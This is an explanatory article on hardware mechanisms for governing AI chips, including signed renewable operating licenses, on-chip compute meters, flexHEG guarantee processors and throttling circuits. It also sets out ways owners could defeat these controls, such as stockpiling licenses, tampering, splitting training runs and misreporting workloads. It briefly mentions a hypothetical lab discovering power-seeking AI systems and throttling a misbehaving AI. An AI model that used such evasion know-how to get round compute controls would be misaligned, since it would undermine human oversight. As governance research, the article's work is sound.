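# On-chip compute metering and renewable operating licenses for AI chips

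## What are compute metering and offline licensing, and what are they for?

Compute metering means counting the work that an artificial intelligence (AI) chip does. Under offline licensing, the chip works only while it has a valid license, which is a short signed message that allows that one chip a limited amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets another license. The scheme is "offline" because a license can arrive by e-mail or on a memory stick, so the chip needs no network connection. Researchers have proposed combining metering and licensing so that one government, or several together, could limit how much computing goes into advanced AI and cut it off in an emergency.

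### Chips, operations and signatures

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Its work is counted in operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would need about a month. Leading developers use chips in those numbers, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

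The proposals target chips because of this need for hardware. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it around the world, but a chip is a physical object that only a few companies know how to make. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so O'Gara and colleagues expect that rules for them would affect little else.

The schemes build on firmware and digital signatures, two standard parts of computer security. Firmware is the low-level code stored on a device, and a secured chip will not start unless its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A chip that stores the public key of the issuer (the body, or group of bodies, that signs licenses) can therefore check a license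 without contacting anyone.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample license. The license is valid for one specific chip, has an identification number so that the owner cannot use it twice, and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the timing pulses that synchronize a chip's circuits. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, it lasts a little under eight days. This kind of license is different from an export license, which permits a sale.

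### Reporting, switching and budgeting

Discussions of these chips often run together three functions that need different things from the hardware.

A meter can report a chip's work without limiting it, leaving someone to read the number and act if it is too high. The chip counts its work and signs the readings with its own key, so a regulator knows they came from that chip. O'Gara and colleagues call this compute accounting and suggest it for laws that require developers to declare large training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator who produces verified records of every job in a data center. If the operations in those records add up to everything the chips could have done, the chips had no capacity left for a hidden training run.

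A license can also work purely as a switch. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles as a way to track hours of use. He wanted to turn chips on or off, "not provide fine-grained usage controls". An approved owner keeps receiving licenses, without a limit on how much they compute. Intel already sells something similar, called Intel On Demand, where customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions of a processor they own.

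The third function is to enforce a compute budget. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which each chip is allowed a finite number of operations, and training above a certain scale is possible only if an outside authority renews the allowance. If the quota for the period has been used up, the issuer may refuse renewal even to an owner who has broken no rule.

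The meter has to be more accurate if the license is a budget than if it is a switch. If a chip records only half of its cycles, a switch license meant to last one week lasts two, so an approved owner renews less often and a thief gets one extra week of use. The same fault under a budget doubles the amount of computing every owner can do. A design that works well against smuggling could therefore be nearly useless for holding a laboratory to a quota.

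Reports on compute metering and offline licensing often also discuss location checks and remote attestation. Location checks estimate where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places, but do not by themselves limit how much it computes. Remote attestation produces a signed report, which an outsider can trust, of the firmware or software on a chip, but it does not stop the chip from running.

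### Permission that runs out

Letting every chip run until a regulator sends a stop command would fail against the owners who worry regulators most, because whoever holds a chip controls what information reaches it. Petrie and colleagues point out that such an owner could block any stop signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same argument about chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

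The designs withhold permission by default, like a train that stops unless its driver keeps pressing a pedal. In Petrie's 2025 version, the allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. It rises only when a valid license arrives and falls by one with each authorized operation, and the circuits halt when it reaches zero. The regulator can therefore disable a chip without finding it, by ceasing to sign licenses for it.

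Offline licensing has drawbacks. It cannot distinguish a smuggler from an honest operator whose connection has failed, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days and, as a last resort, carrying them to the data center on a storage device. Withdrawing permission is also slow, because a chip keeps working until its existing licenses run out, including any that the owner has saved up. And an issuer could shut down the chips of a company or a country by not renewing their licenses. As a partial remedy, Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline that no issuer could take away, in which a chip without a license could still work in small clusters or run approved models.

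### From an export rule to chip designs

The US government prompted the first round of proposals. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, tightened the rules on selling AI chips abroad in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). It also asked for technical solutions that would make some chips exempt from those rules. The Bureau wanted to keep exported chips from working together in the large numbers used to train powerful models. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators with fast links to one another but with outside traffic limited to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. That example restricts networking and involves no meter, but the Bureau also invited other hardware-based ways to limit such training.

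Two reports followed in January 2024. One, *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips. A security module on every high-performance data center AI chip would check for current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either were missing, the module would block the chip from operating. The report paired this with verification, in which users prove claims about what they are doing with their chips. Licenses would give a regulator some recourse against users who refused to take part or were found to have bought their chips illegally. The report found that much of the necessary circuitry already ships in products from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but warned that commercial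 versions do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

The other report came from RAND, a US research organization. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle takes up the Bureau's wording about exempting chips. They proposed offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues, Kulp among them, later broke down into three parts:

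- a license, which states how much work the chip may do;
- a meter, which could count operations, but also running time, energy, or bytes moved to memory;
- a throttling action, which takes effect when the license is used up and might slow one function, such as memory transfers, or shut off everything.

RAND's alternative was the "fixed set", which is much closer to the Bureau's own example. The chips come joined in a pod. Each can exchange data at high speed only with the others in its pod, and the link to the outside is too slow to combine many pods into one large training run. A fixed set needs no renewals, and so no issuer who might abuse them. But nobody can withdraw permission from a pod after the sale, and there is no cap on the total number of operations it can do over the years. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must swap them,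 which is awkward when membership is permanent, and that a few tampered devices might carry results from pod to pod. They also expect that better methods of training across distant clusters with low-bandwidth links would weaken limits of this kind more than licensing would be weakened.

The idea of rationing appeared the next month in *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a reply to the Bureau from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The paper describes an authority that would allocate the computing cycles a large training run needs, which is closer to a budget than to an on/off switch.

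The CNAS and RAND reports had surveyed a range of mechanisms. Petrie's April 2024 paper focused on finding the simplest offline license that could work, ideally one that manufacturers could deliver to chips already in data centers through a firmware update.

A more ambitious line of work began that summer under the name flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), from July, required that there be no workable way around the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. In August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turned these requirements into a design. The AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure beside a second processor that inspects what goes in and out. New rules take effect only if enough of the authorized parties have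 signed them, and the chip stops working if its owner skips a required update, perhaps due every three months. Licensing is one of many possible rules in this design, as is a cap on the operations in a single training run.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the full account, which came out in three parts in April 2025. It calls the second processor the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

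In a September 2025 paper, Petrie returned to the plain switch and proposed a way to make it much harder to break. Because firmware is a single point of failure, he would spread thousands of small circuits across each chip, each checking for a license separately. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. FlexHEG lets an issuer regulate far more, but it requires a far more complicated device. All of this work was still at an early stage in 2025, when O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing for AI chips "nascent".

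### What the licenses would be for

The most immediate purpose is to make stolen and smuggled chips worthless. Under Petrie's 2024 scheme, a stolen chip would run only until its license ended. A smuggler would have to keep filing false applications, and if inspectors found chips missing, the issuer could stop licensing them. This use also gives manufacturers a reason to cooperate, because governments might let them sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules now exclude. O'Gara and colleagues caution that a government might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before rolling back existing controls.

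A second purpose is to withdraw permission to use chips after a dangerous discovery. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory finding that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to create biological weapons. Regulators could then withhold licenses everywhere while they worked out what to do. This works only if the chips were built with the lock beforehand. CNAS therefore recommended building in the security features early, and noted that nobody would have to use them immediately.

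Licenses could also enforce an agreement between states. Rival governments hesitate to restrain their own developers without some assurance that the others are doing the same. A lock that requires signatures from most or all of them would provide that assurance. Petrie and colleagues see an advantage over inspections and penalties, because a rule enforced on the chip prevents the violation, even by a terrorist group that does not fear punishment or a state strong enough to resist it. They also acknowledge that whoever sets the rules gains great power over every chip with very few resources.

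The last purpose, limiting research compute, is the hardest to achieve with these designs. Research compute is the computing used for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, as opposed to final training runs and service to customers. The worry is that AI might speed up its own development and give one developer a massive lead. A cap on single training runs would not help much, because a laboratory could run any number of small experiments under it, and only a limit on their total compute would restrict them.

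Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement close to this. Authorities would approve popular models and other common workloads as safe, chips that serve customers would run those without a license, and only owners who wanted chips for development would have to apply for one. An allowance for the remaining chips would then be, in effect, an allowance for research. But a laboratory could also use an approved model to work on its own experiments, on chips that need no license, and the same report acknowledges that the hardware cannot verify who benefits from a given job.

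## How does a chip check a license, count down and stop?

Petrie's firmware lock of 2024, his embedded lock of 2025 and flexHEG all use a signed license and an allowance that falls as the chip works. They differ in where they check the license and count down the allowance, which determines how much new hardware each one needs and whether it could work on chips already in data centers.

### A lock made of firmware

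The license in Petrie's 2024 design is a small file that holds the chip's identity, a license number, the allowance in clock cycles and the issuer's signature. The issuer's public key is part of the chip's firmware. If an owner swapped in a different key, the firmware would change, so the manufacturer's signature on it would no longer match and the chip would not start.

The chip follows a short loop:

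1. At power-on, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks in its storage for a license. The license must match this chip's identity, have a higher number than any the chip has used before, grant a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example) and carry a valid signature.
3. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting more licenses and does no computation until one arrives.
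4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number and then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the license number before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power after the allowance was added but before the number was recorded, then load the same file again. Accepting only higher numbers also keeps the record small, because the chip stores one number instead of a list of every license it has used. The drawback is that owners must load their licenses in order, since a chip that has used number 12 will reject number 11. Storage can hold several unused licenses, so work need not stop each time one runs out.

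Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, but he gives no clock rate. The license would last about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, or 7.7 days at the 1.5 billion assumed earlier. The meter counts every cycle, whether or not the chip is doing useful work, so an idle chip with its clock running uses up its license as fast as a busy one.

Most of this relies on security features that manufacturers already build in for other reasons. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature at start-up and blocks altered firmware, but old firmware with no licensing code would still pass because the manufacturer signed it too. To block old versions, the chip needs rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number that can only go up and rejects any firmware below it. The chip also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite, to hold the chip's identity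 and the number of the last license used.

Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip lists secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 must also have the protected memory, because rollback protection cannot work without it. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how chips of the H100's generation and the next one start up. A dedicated security processor inside the chip starts first, running code that nobody can change, and checks that other firmware can be trusted before any of it runs.

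Public documents do not show how much of the protected memory is free. Petrie guesses at tens or hundreds of bits, each a tiny fuse that the chip can blow but never restore. If each license uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses can accept 100 licenses, and at 6.8 days each it would run out in under two years. To last five years, each license would have to run for about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip with no free protected memory could instead generate a random number at start-up and send it to the issuer, who would sign it and send it back. The chip would not need to remember old licenses, but it could not start without the issuer's reply.

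The same shortage of protected memory explains why the chip loses its unused allowance when the power goes off. The meter changes constantly, so it would need memory that only the chip can rewrite. In ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents while the meter was full and restore the copy whenever it ran low. Signing the stored reading would not help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie therefore lets the reading be lost when the power goes off. An honest operator whose chip restarts four days into a 6.8-day license loses the other 2.8 days and has to load the next license. A thief also loses the remaining allowance, because moving a chip means unplugging it. Only unused licenses in storage are preserved.

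Petrie says little about how the chip halts, because that depends on details of each chip that manufacturers do not publish. He mainly advises tying the comparison of meter and allowance to something the chip must do often and cannot easily skip. Otherwise an owner might find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In Petrie's 2025 design, thousands of small circuits that he calls security blocks sit among the circuits that do the computing. Each block has a generator for nonces (numbers used only once), a circuit for checking signatures, a counter for its allowance, and a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. That logic can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1.

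To renew its license, each block generates a nonce. A small controller on the chip gathers the nonces and sends them to the issuer, normally through the owner. The issuer signs a license for each nonce, and the controller delivers each license to its block. The block checks the signature and the nonce before adding to its allowance. Nobody has to trust the controller, the owner or the network, because a forged or misdirected license fails the check.

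Each block keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid license, and falls by one with each authorized operation. The block halts when its allowance reaches zero. Because every block starts from zero, it has no stored count to protect while the power is off, and an owner gains nothing by restarting the chip. Each new license adds to the remaining allowance, so an operator can renew early and avoid a gap. Each block counts only the operations it controls, so a block that routes data would presumably count packets, not arithmetic. That is enough for an on/off switch, but an issuer who wanted to enforce a budget in FLOP would first have to establish how much arithmetic goes with each packet.

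A block must also check that a license is fresh, meaning that nobody has used it before. Petrie offers two ways. The first is a random 128-bit nonce. An old license would work again only if the block generated the same nonce twice, and Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce matching any earlier license at about 10⁻²⁵. He assumes 36 trillion earlier licenses, but the factors he lists (a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years) multiply to 3.65 trillion. His total is right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses elsewhere, and the risk is negligible either way.

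The other way to make a nonce is with a permanent counter. The block joins its identity number to a count of the licenses it has used, which gives a nonce that cannot recur as long as the count keeps rising. The block stores the count in antifuses, which are connections that become permanent once a high voltage makes them. Daily licenses for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million on a chip with 10,000 blocks.

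Each method has a weak point. Outsiders find it hard to verify that a random number generator is random, and an attacker might push it toward numbers it has produced before. A counter depends on a high-voltage supply outside the block. If an attacker disables the supply, the count stops rising and an old license may work again. Petrie suggests putting both kinds of block on the same chip.

Petrie's estimate of the space required is sound. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. They would take up the same share of the chip's area only if they were packed as densely as the rest of it. The 0.5% also leaves out the antifuses and the wiring that carries nonces and licenses.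 Even if the true figure were several times higher, space would not be the main obstacle. Petrie is more concerned about fitting thousands of extra circuits into a layout where signals must arrive on time, and about getting the leading chip designers to do the work.

Exchanging nonces and licenses may be a bigger burden than the circuits. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks sends out 16 kilobytes at each renewal, close to Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes. A chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes, and for a cluster of 100,000 such chips, the issuer would have to sign a billion licenses at each renewal. Operators of data centers that are cut off from the internet for security may also object to sending out any data, because they cannot easily tell a random nonce from a stolen secret.

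Petrie's design makes attacks harder because defeating one block unlocks only one small part of the chip, and the blocks that remain locked will spoil the computation. In most computer security, by contrast, an attacker needs to find only one hole. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If every chip took thousands of precise physical edits, an attacker would need to make tens of millions of edits, each right beside logic that has to keep working.

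However many blocks a chip has, a mistake in their common circuit design or a stolen signing key could open them all at once. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. In his example of a block without cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid license consists of those 50 bits. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret, and so about 25 of the next 50 bits. Guessing the other 25 would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one a second. Because each license reveals part of the secret, these blocks would get new licenses only about once a month.

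### A second processor beside the chip

In flexHEG, the separate guarantee processor does the checking. In the most thorough version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a component that Petrie and Aarne call the interlock. The guarantee processor can read, encrypt and cut off this traffic. It does not have to rely on the AI chip's internal workings, which makes it easier to use the same design with chips from different manufacturers.

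The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which is heaviest close to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with about 3% for the links between neighboring chips and about 0.5% for the wider network. This is one reason they favor putting the guarantee processor on the network card. Another is that data center operators can already replace that card. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards alongside Nvidia's chips.

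Unlike the other two kinds of license, a flexHEG license can force an owner to accept new rules. Each license specifies the minimum version of the rules that the chip must run. Suppose a chip is running version 7 when the authorities issue version 8, and the owner chooses not to install it. The chip keeps working until its license expires. The next license requires version 8 or later, so the guarantee processor blocks the chip until the owner installs the update.

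The guarantee processor stores a list of authorized signers and the number of signatures an update needs, perhaps three out of five. It computes a digital fingerprint of the new rules, counts the valid signatures on it from different signers, and accepts the update if there are enough. An update can also change the list or the required number, so the parties who control the rules can hand that control to others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower approval threshold for small adjustments within a fixed range than for replacing the whole system.

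The guarantee processor can measure a license's life with a real-time clock or a cycle counter. A clock makes the license expire on schedule whether or not the owner uses the chip, but with a cycle counter, an owner could leave the chip idle and save up working time for a period when the issuer has stopped renewing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reveal such saving.

If licenses are numbered in order, a chip can check them by itself, so they could enter an isolated data center through a data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction. Random nonces need a two-way link because the issuer has to receive the chip's nonce before signing a license. But they also prevent an owner from stockpiling licenses, because nobody can prepare one before the chip has generated its request.

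Because the guarantee processor can inspect the work, a license need not cover everything the chip does. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that handle ordinary jobs freely but require a license for a very large training run, or even a signature for that particular run. Firmware licensing could achieve some of this if auditors judged the chip's work, since the chip itself would still only count and stop. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an issuer could withhold the next license until auditors have seen evidence that the owner used the chips properly.

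### Slowing down instead of stopping

When a license runs out, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes how circuits might do this. Their purpose is to restrain a misbehaving AI system on orders from a detector or an outside authority, but a license's expiry could trigger the same slowdown.

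The circuits that Ma and colleagues tested restrict a chip's access to its own fast memory. The test used a detailed software simulation of an Nvidia A100 running the calculations that language models use to answer requests. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer piece by piece. Cutting the largest on-chip memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80% and barely affected answer generation. Making the L2 cache eight times slower to respond slowed answer generation by 80% and left prompt processing almost unchanged. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The added circuitry used fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells.

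Throttling is gentler than a full stop on an honest operator whose renewal arrives late, but it suits licenses that only permit or withhold full speed better than licenses that cap total work. An unlicensed chip throttled to a fifth of its speed can keep working at that rate for as long as the owner likes. An issuer would have to subtract that work from the quota or accept that the quota is not a true limit.

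### Which parts exist

The table compares the three designs.

| | Firmware lock | Embedded lock | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the counter is | One meter, run by the chip's firmware | A separate counter in each of thousands of blocks | In the guarantee processor, on the chip or near it |
| Permanent memory | For the last license number, unless the chip requests each license with a random number | None with random nonces; about 2,000 one-time bits per block with a permanent counter | For keys, the current rules and records of use |
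| Chips already sold | Yes, through a signed update, if the chip has the security features | No | Possibly, through a replacement network card or another added part |
| State of development | Design on paper, using features that already ship | Design on paper | Prototypes of some parts, no complete device |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed much the same choice. He objects that the embedded blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single boundary to protect them, and that a guarantee processor, though easier to enclose, becomes a single point of failure. Each design partly avoids the other's weakness, and Petrie himself lists a secure enclosure among the extra defenses for his blocks. Ansari also points out that nobody has published a figure for how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic. The encryption estimates above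 cover only part of that slowdown.

The cheapest option Ansari considers is to adapt the H100's existing counters, which track operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. He rates this option the weakest against a determined attacker because Nvidia built the counters to find faults and firmware can access them. He would use them first where operators cooperate, and keep enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

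Some working demonstrations exist, but each covers only part of the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents one that the Institute built with Mithril Security, a start-up. The owner of an AI model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own machines inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The owner receives trustworthy reports of how much computing the model does and can switch it off. These controls apply to the model, not the chip, so the borrower could still run something else on the same processor. The demonstration also used general-purpose processors, which are slow for this work, and the Institute said that some hardware attacks still needed attention.

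For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. The company TamperSec is developing the enclosure half of the design, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. The guarantee processor is further from completion, and Petrie and Aarne estimated that designing an open-source version would take 10 to 40 person-years. For the embedded lock, Ma and colleagues cite *Security Block Architecture*, a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos. The throttling circuits that Ma and colleagues designed exist only in simulation.

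None of these is an AI chip that counts its own work and stops when a license runs out. In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip metering in his category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The lack of a prototype is most surprising for the firmware lock, since Petrie thought a proof of concept might take only three months and a sturdier version six. But secure boot, which would protect the lock from the chip's owner, lets the chip run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so outside researchers can't try the lock on a real AI chip.

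## What should the meter count, on one chip and across a training run?

A license that works as an on/off switch can use almost any meter that rises while the chip runs. A license that sets a compute budget needs a meter that tracks the arithmetic used to build AI models, and none of the usual candidates does this well by itself. Besides units that a chip could count itself, regulators could use chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, as Ansari points out, but their records leave out chips that AI developers run in their own data centers.

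| Unit | What it tracks | What distorts it | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Running time, adjusted for clock speed | Idle time, number format, chip generation | Cycle counters on the chip |
| Operations | Arithmetic performed | Number format, skipped zeros, repeated work | Estimates from instruction counts or from how long the matrix circuits are busy |
| Data moved | Traffic to memory or between chips | Number format, how often the chip reuses data | Byte counters on the links between chips |
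| Energy | Electricity used | Number format, the values in the data, voltage, cooling | A counter on the chip, or a meter outside it |
| Chip-hours | Time in use or on rent | Idle time, clock speed, number format, chip generation | Cloud billing records |

Clock cycles are the easiest to count. Petrie chose them for his firmware lock partly because every AI chip can track them, and partly because a chip probably has several clocks it could compare to detect tampering. But an idle cycle uses as much of the allowance as a busy one.

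A chip can do very different amounts of arithmetic in the same number of cycles. When it runs a language model for one user at a time, it has to read all of the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory for each word it generates. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so it would do about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, or 0.3% of a peak of 10¹⁵. If it served a hundred users at once, it could use each weight a hundred times for each read and do a hundred times as much arithmetic in the same number of cycles.

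A budget in bytes read from memory would not fix this, because the chip reads 3 terabytes a second in both cases. It would also favor training, which reuses data heavily, over serving customers at small scale. Traffic between chips is a better sign of a large training run, but O'Gara and colleagues also associate it with running large models for users.

Energy has the advantage that an inspector can measure it from outside the chip, with an instrument the owner does not control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how closely energy use tracks computation on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. Changing only the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the values being multiplied changed it by nearly another factor of two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. They concluded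 that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. Energy is therefore more useful as a check on another meter than as the unit of a budget.

### From cycles to operations

We can estimate how many operations a cycle license allows by using a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a clock of 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is close to an H100. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other, so we assume that this one averages 40% of its peak. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, calls this share model FLOPs utilization. It is the operations per second that the model's calculations require, divided by the combined peak speed of all the chips.

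Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles then converts as follows:

- 10¹⁵ cycles ÷ 1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days
- 588,000 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 2.35 × 10²⁰ operations
- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 2.35 × 10²⁰ operations per license ≈ 425,000 licenses

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore use about 425,000 chip-licenses, or 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days, with each chip using a little over four licenses. If the same cluster averaged only 20% of its peak, it would use twice as many licenses to train the same model.

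The result also depends on the number format. AI chips can calculate with long numbers, which are more precise, or with short ones, which need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. Kimpson and colleagues cite published peaks for the A100 of 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 8.2 days at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the top clock speed in their tests. The table assumes 40% of the peak in every format.

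| Number format on an A100 | Peak, trillion operations a second | Operations per license | Licenses for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 19.5 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 18 million |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 156 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 million |
| 16-bit | 312 | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 million |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 565,000 |

The cycle count is the same in every row, but the number of operations varies 32-fold. Few developers would train a large model in the slowest format, so the more realistic worry is a move from 16 bits to 8, which doubles the arithmetic that each license allows. The last row counts integer operations, which are not FLOP, so a meter that counted only FLOP would miss them. The US executive order of 2023 covered both integer and floating-point operations.

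An issuer could weight each operation by the bit length of its numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security already does this when it rates chips for export, by multiplying operations per second by bits per operation. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 624 trillion at 8 bits, so the weighting cancels the shorter format's advantage and gives both a score of 4,992. A developer who learned to train in 8 bits would still get twice as many operations from the same budget, and the issuer would have to decide whether to allow that.

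Newer chips do more per cycle too. At its 16-bit peak, an A100 performs about 221,000 operations per cycle, and the chip in the first example performs 588,000. A license for 10¹⁵ cycles therefore allows 2.7 times as many operations on the newer chip, so an issuer that budgets in cycles needs a separate conversion rate for each chip model.

The simplest safe rule is to count every cycle as if the chip were running at its peak speed. The sample license would then count as 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or twice that if the chip runs twice as fast in 8 bits and the issuer assumes every cycle does so. No owner could exceed the budget by working more efficiently. But an honest developer training in 16 bits at 40% of the peak would use up the budget after doing two-fifths of the arithmetic it nominally allows, or a fifth if the issuer assumes 8 bits.

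### Which operations count

Even a perfect count of operations needs a rule about what to include. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish the operations a chip executes from those the model's mathematics requires. The first number is often larger because many developers save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. A training step normally consists of a forward pass through the model and a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. Repeating the forward pass to recalculate the discarded results raises the total by about a third, so a meter on the chip would record 1.33 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that its developer reports as 10²⁶.

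Sparse calculation causes the opposite problem. Many large models use only some of their weights for each word, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* estimates their operations from the number of active weights where that number is known. An on-chip meter leaves out the unused weights automatically, because the chip does no arithmetic with them. Zeros within a calculation are harder to handle, because an A100 can skip half of the multiplications in a matrix if two of every four weights are zero. The issuer has to decide whether to count skipped multiplications, which can change the reading by a factor of two.

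### What existing counters provide

Nvidia's chips already collect much of the data a meter would need. Nvidia's *Field Identifiers*, part of the manual for its data center monitoring software, lists counters for elapsed cycles and for cycles in which the matrix circuits were busy, with separate counters for half-precision, integer and double-precision matrix work. It also lists the bytes sent over the links between chips and the energy used. The circuit counters record how long each type of circuit was busy, so someone still has to convert busy cycles into operations.

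A meter could start with the method in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), which estimates the share of its peak throughput a chip is using from its clock speed and the share of time its matrix circuits are busy. The method works for any number format because the result is relative to the peak. To count operations against a budget, the issuer would also have to know the format, since the same share of the peak on an A100 represents twice as many operations in 8 bits as in 16.

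Another approach is to count instructions. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, used an Nvidia profiling tool to count additions, multiplications and combined multiply-and-add instructions. It counted each combined instruction as two operations. One matrix instruction performs many operations, so the study multiplied the matrix instruction count by 2,048, a figure specific to the A100's generation of chips. A regulator could use the same method but would depend on manufacturers for an up-to-date table of multipliers.

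O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset performance counters. The energy reading also restarts whenever the driver (the software the computer uses to control the chip) reloads. A lifetime total would also have to survive a loss of power. Saving it to flash memory after every change would be too slow and would wear the memory out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it about once an hour, with a capacitor holding enough charge to save the final reading if the power fails.

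### Why allowances per chip do not limit a project

An accurate meter on every chip does not limit the size of a model. In the example above, each chip performs at most 2.35 × 10²⁰ operations on one license, but 100,000 chips together reach 10²⁶ in a month.

An issuer can add up the licenses it signs for each owner and use the sum to cap a company's total. But the issuer can't tell from the sum how the company divided the work. The same 425,000 licenses could cover one model trained with 10²⁶ operations or a thousand models trained with 10²³ each. The sum is even less informative with cloud computing, because one owner rents chips to many customers and one customer can rent from several owners.

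A cap on each training run also has a loophole, because a developer can divide one run into several. The developer might stop just below the cap, save the model, and load it as the starting point of a supposedly new run. Or separate clusters might train copies of the model at the same time and occasionally combine the results. Petrie and Aarne add a case of misreporting, in which a company declares that 20% of its data center trains models and 80% serves customers, while the whole data center trains a single model.

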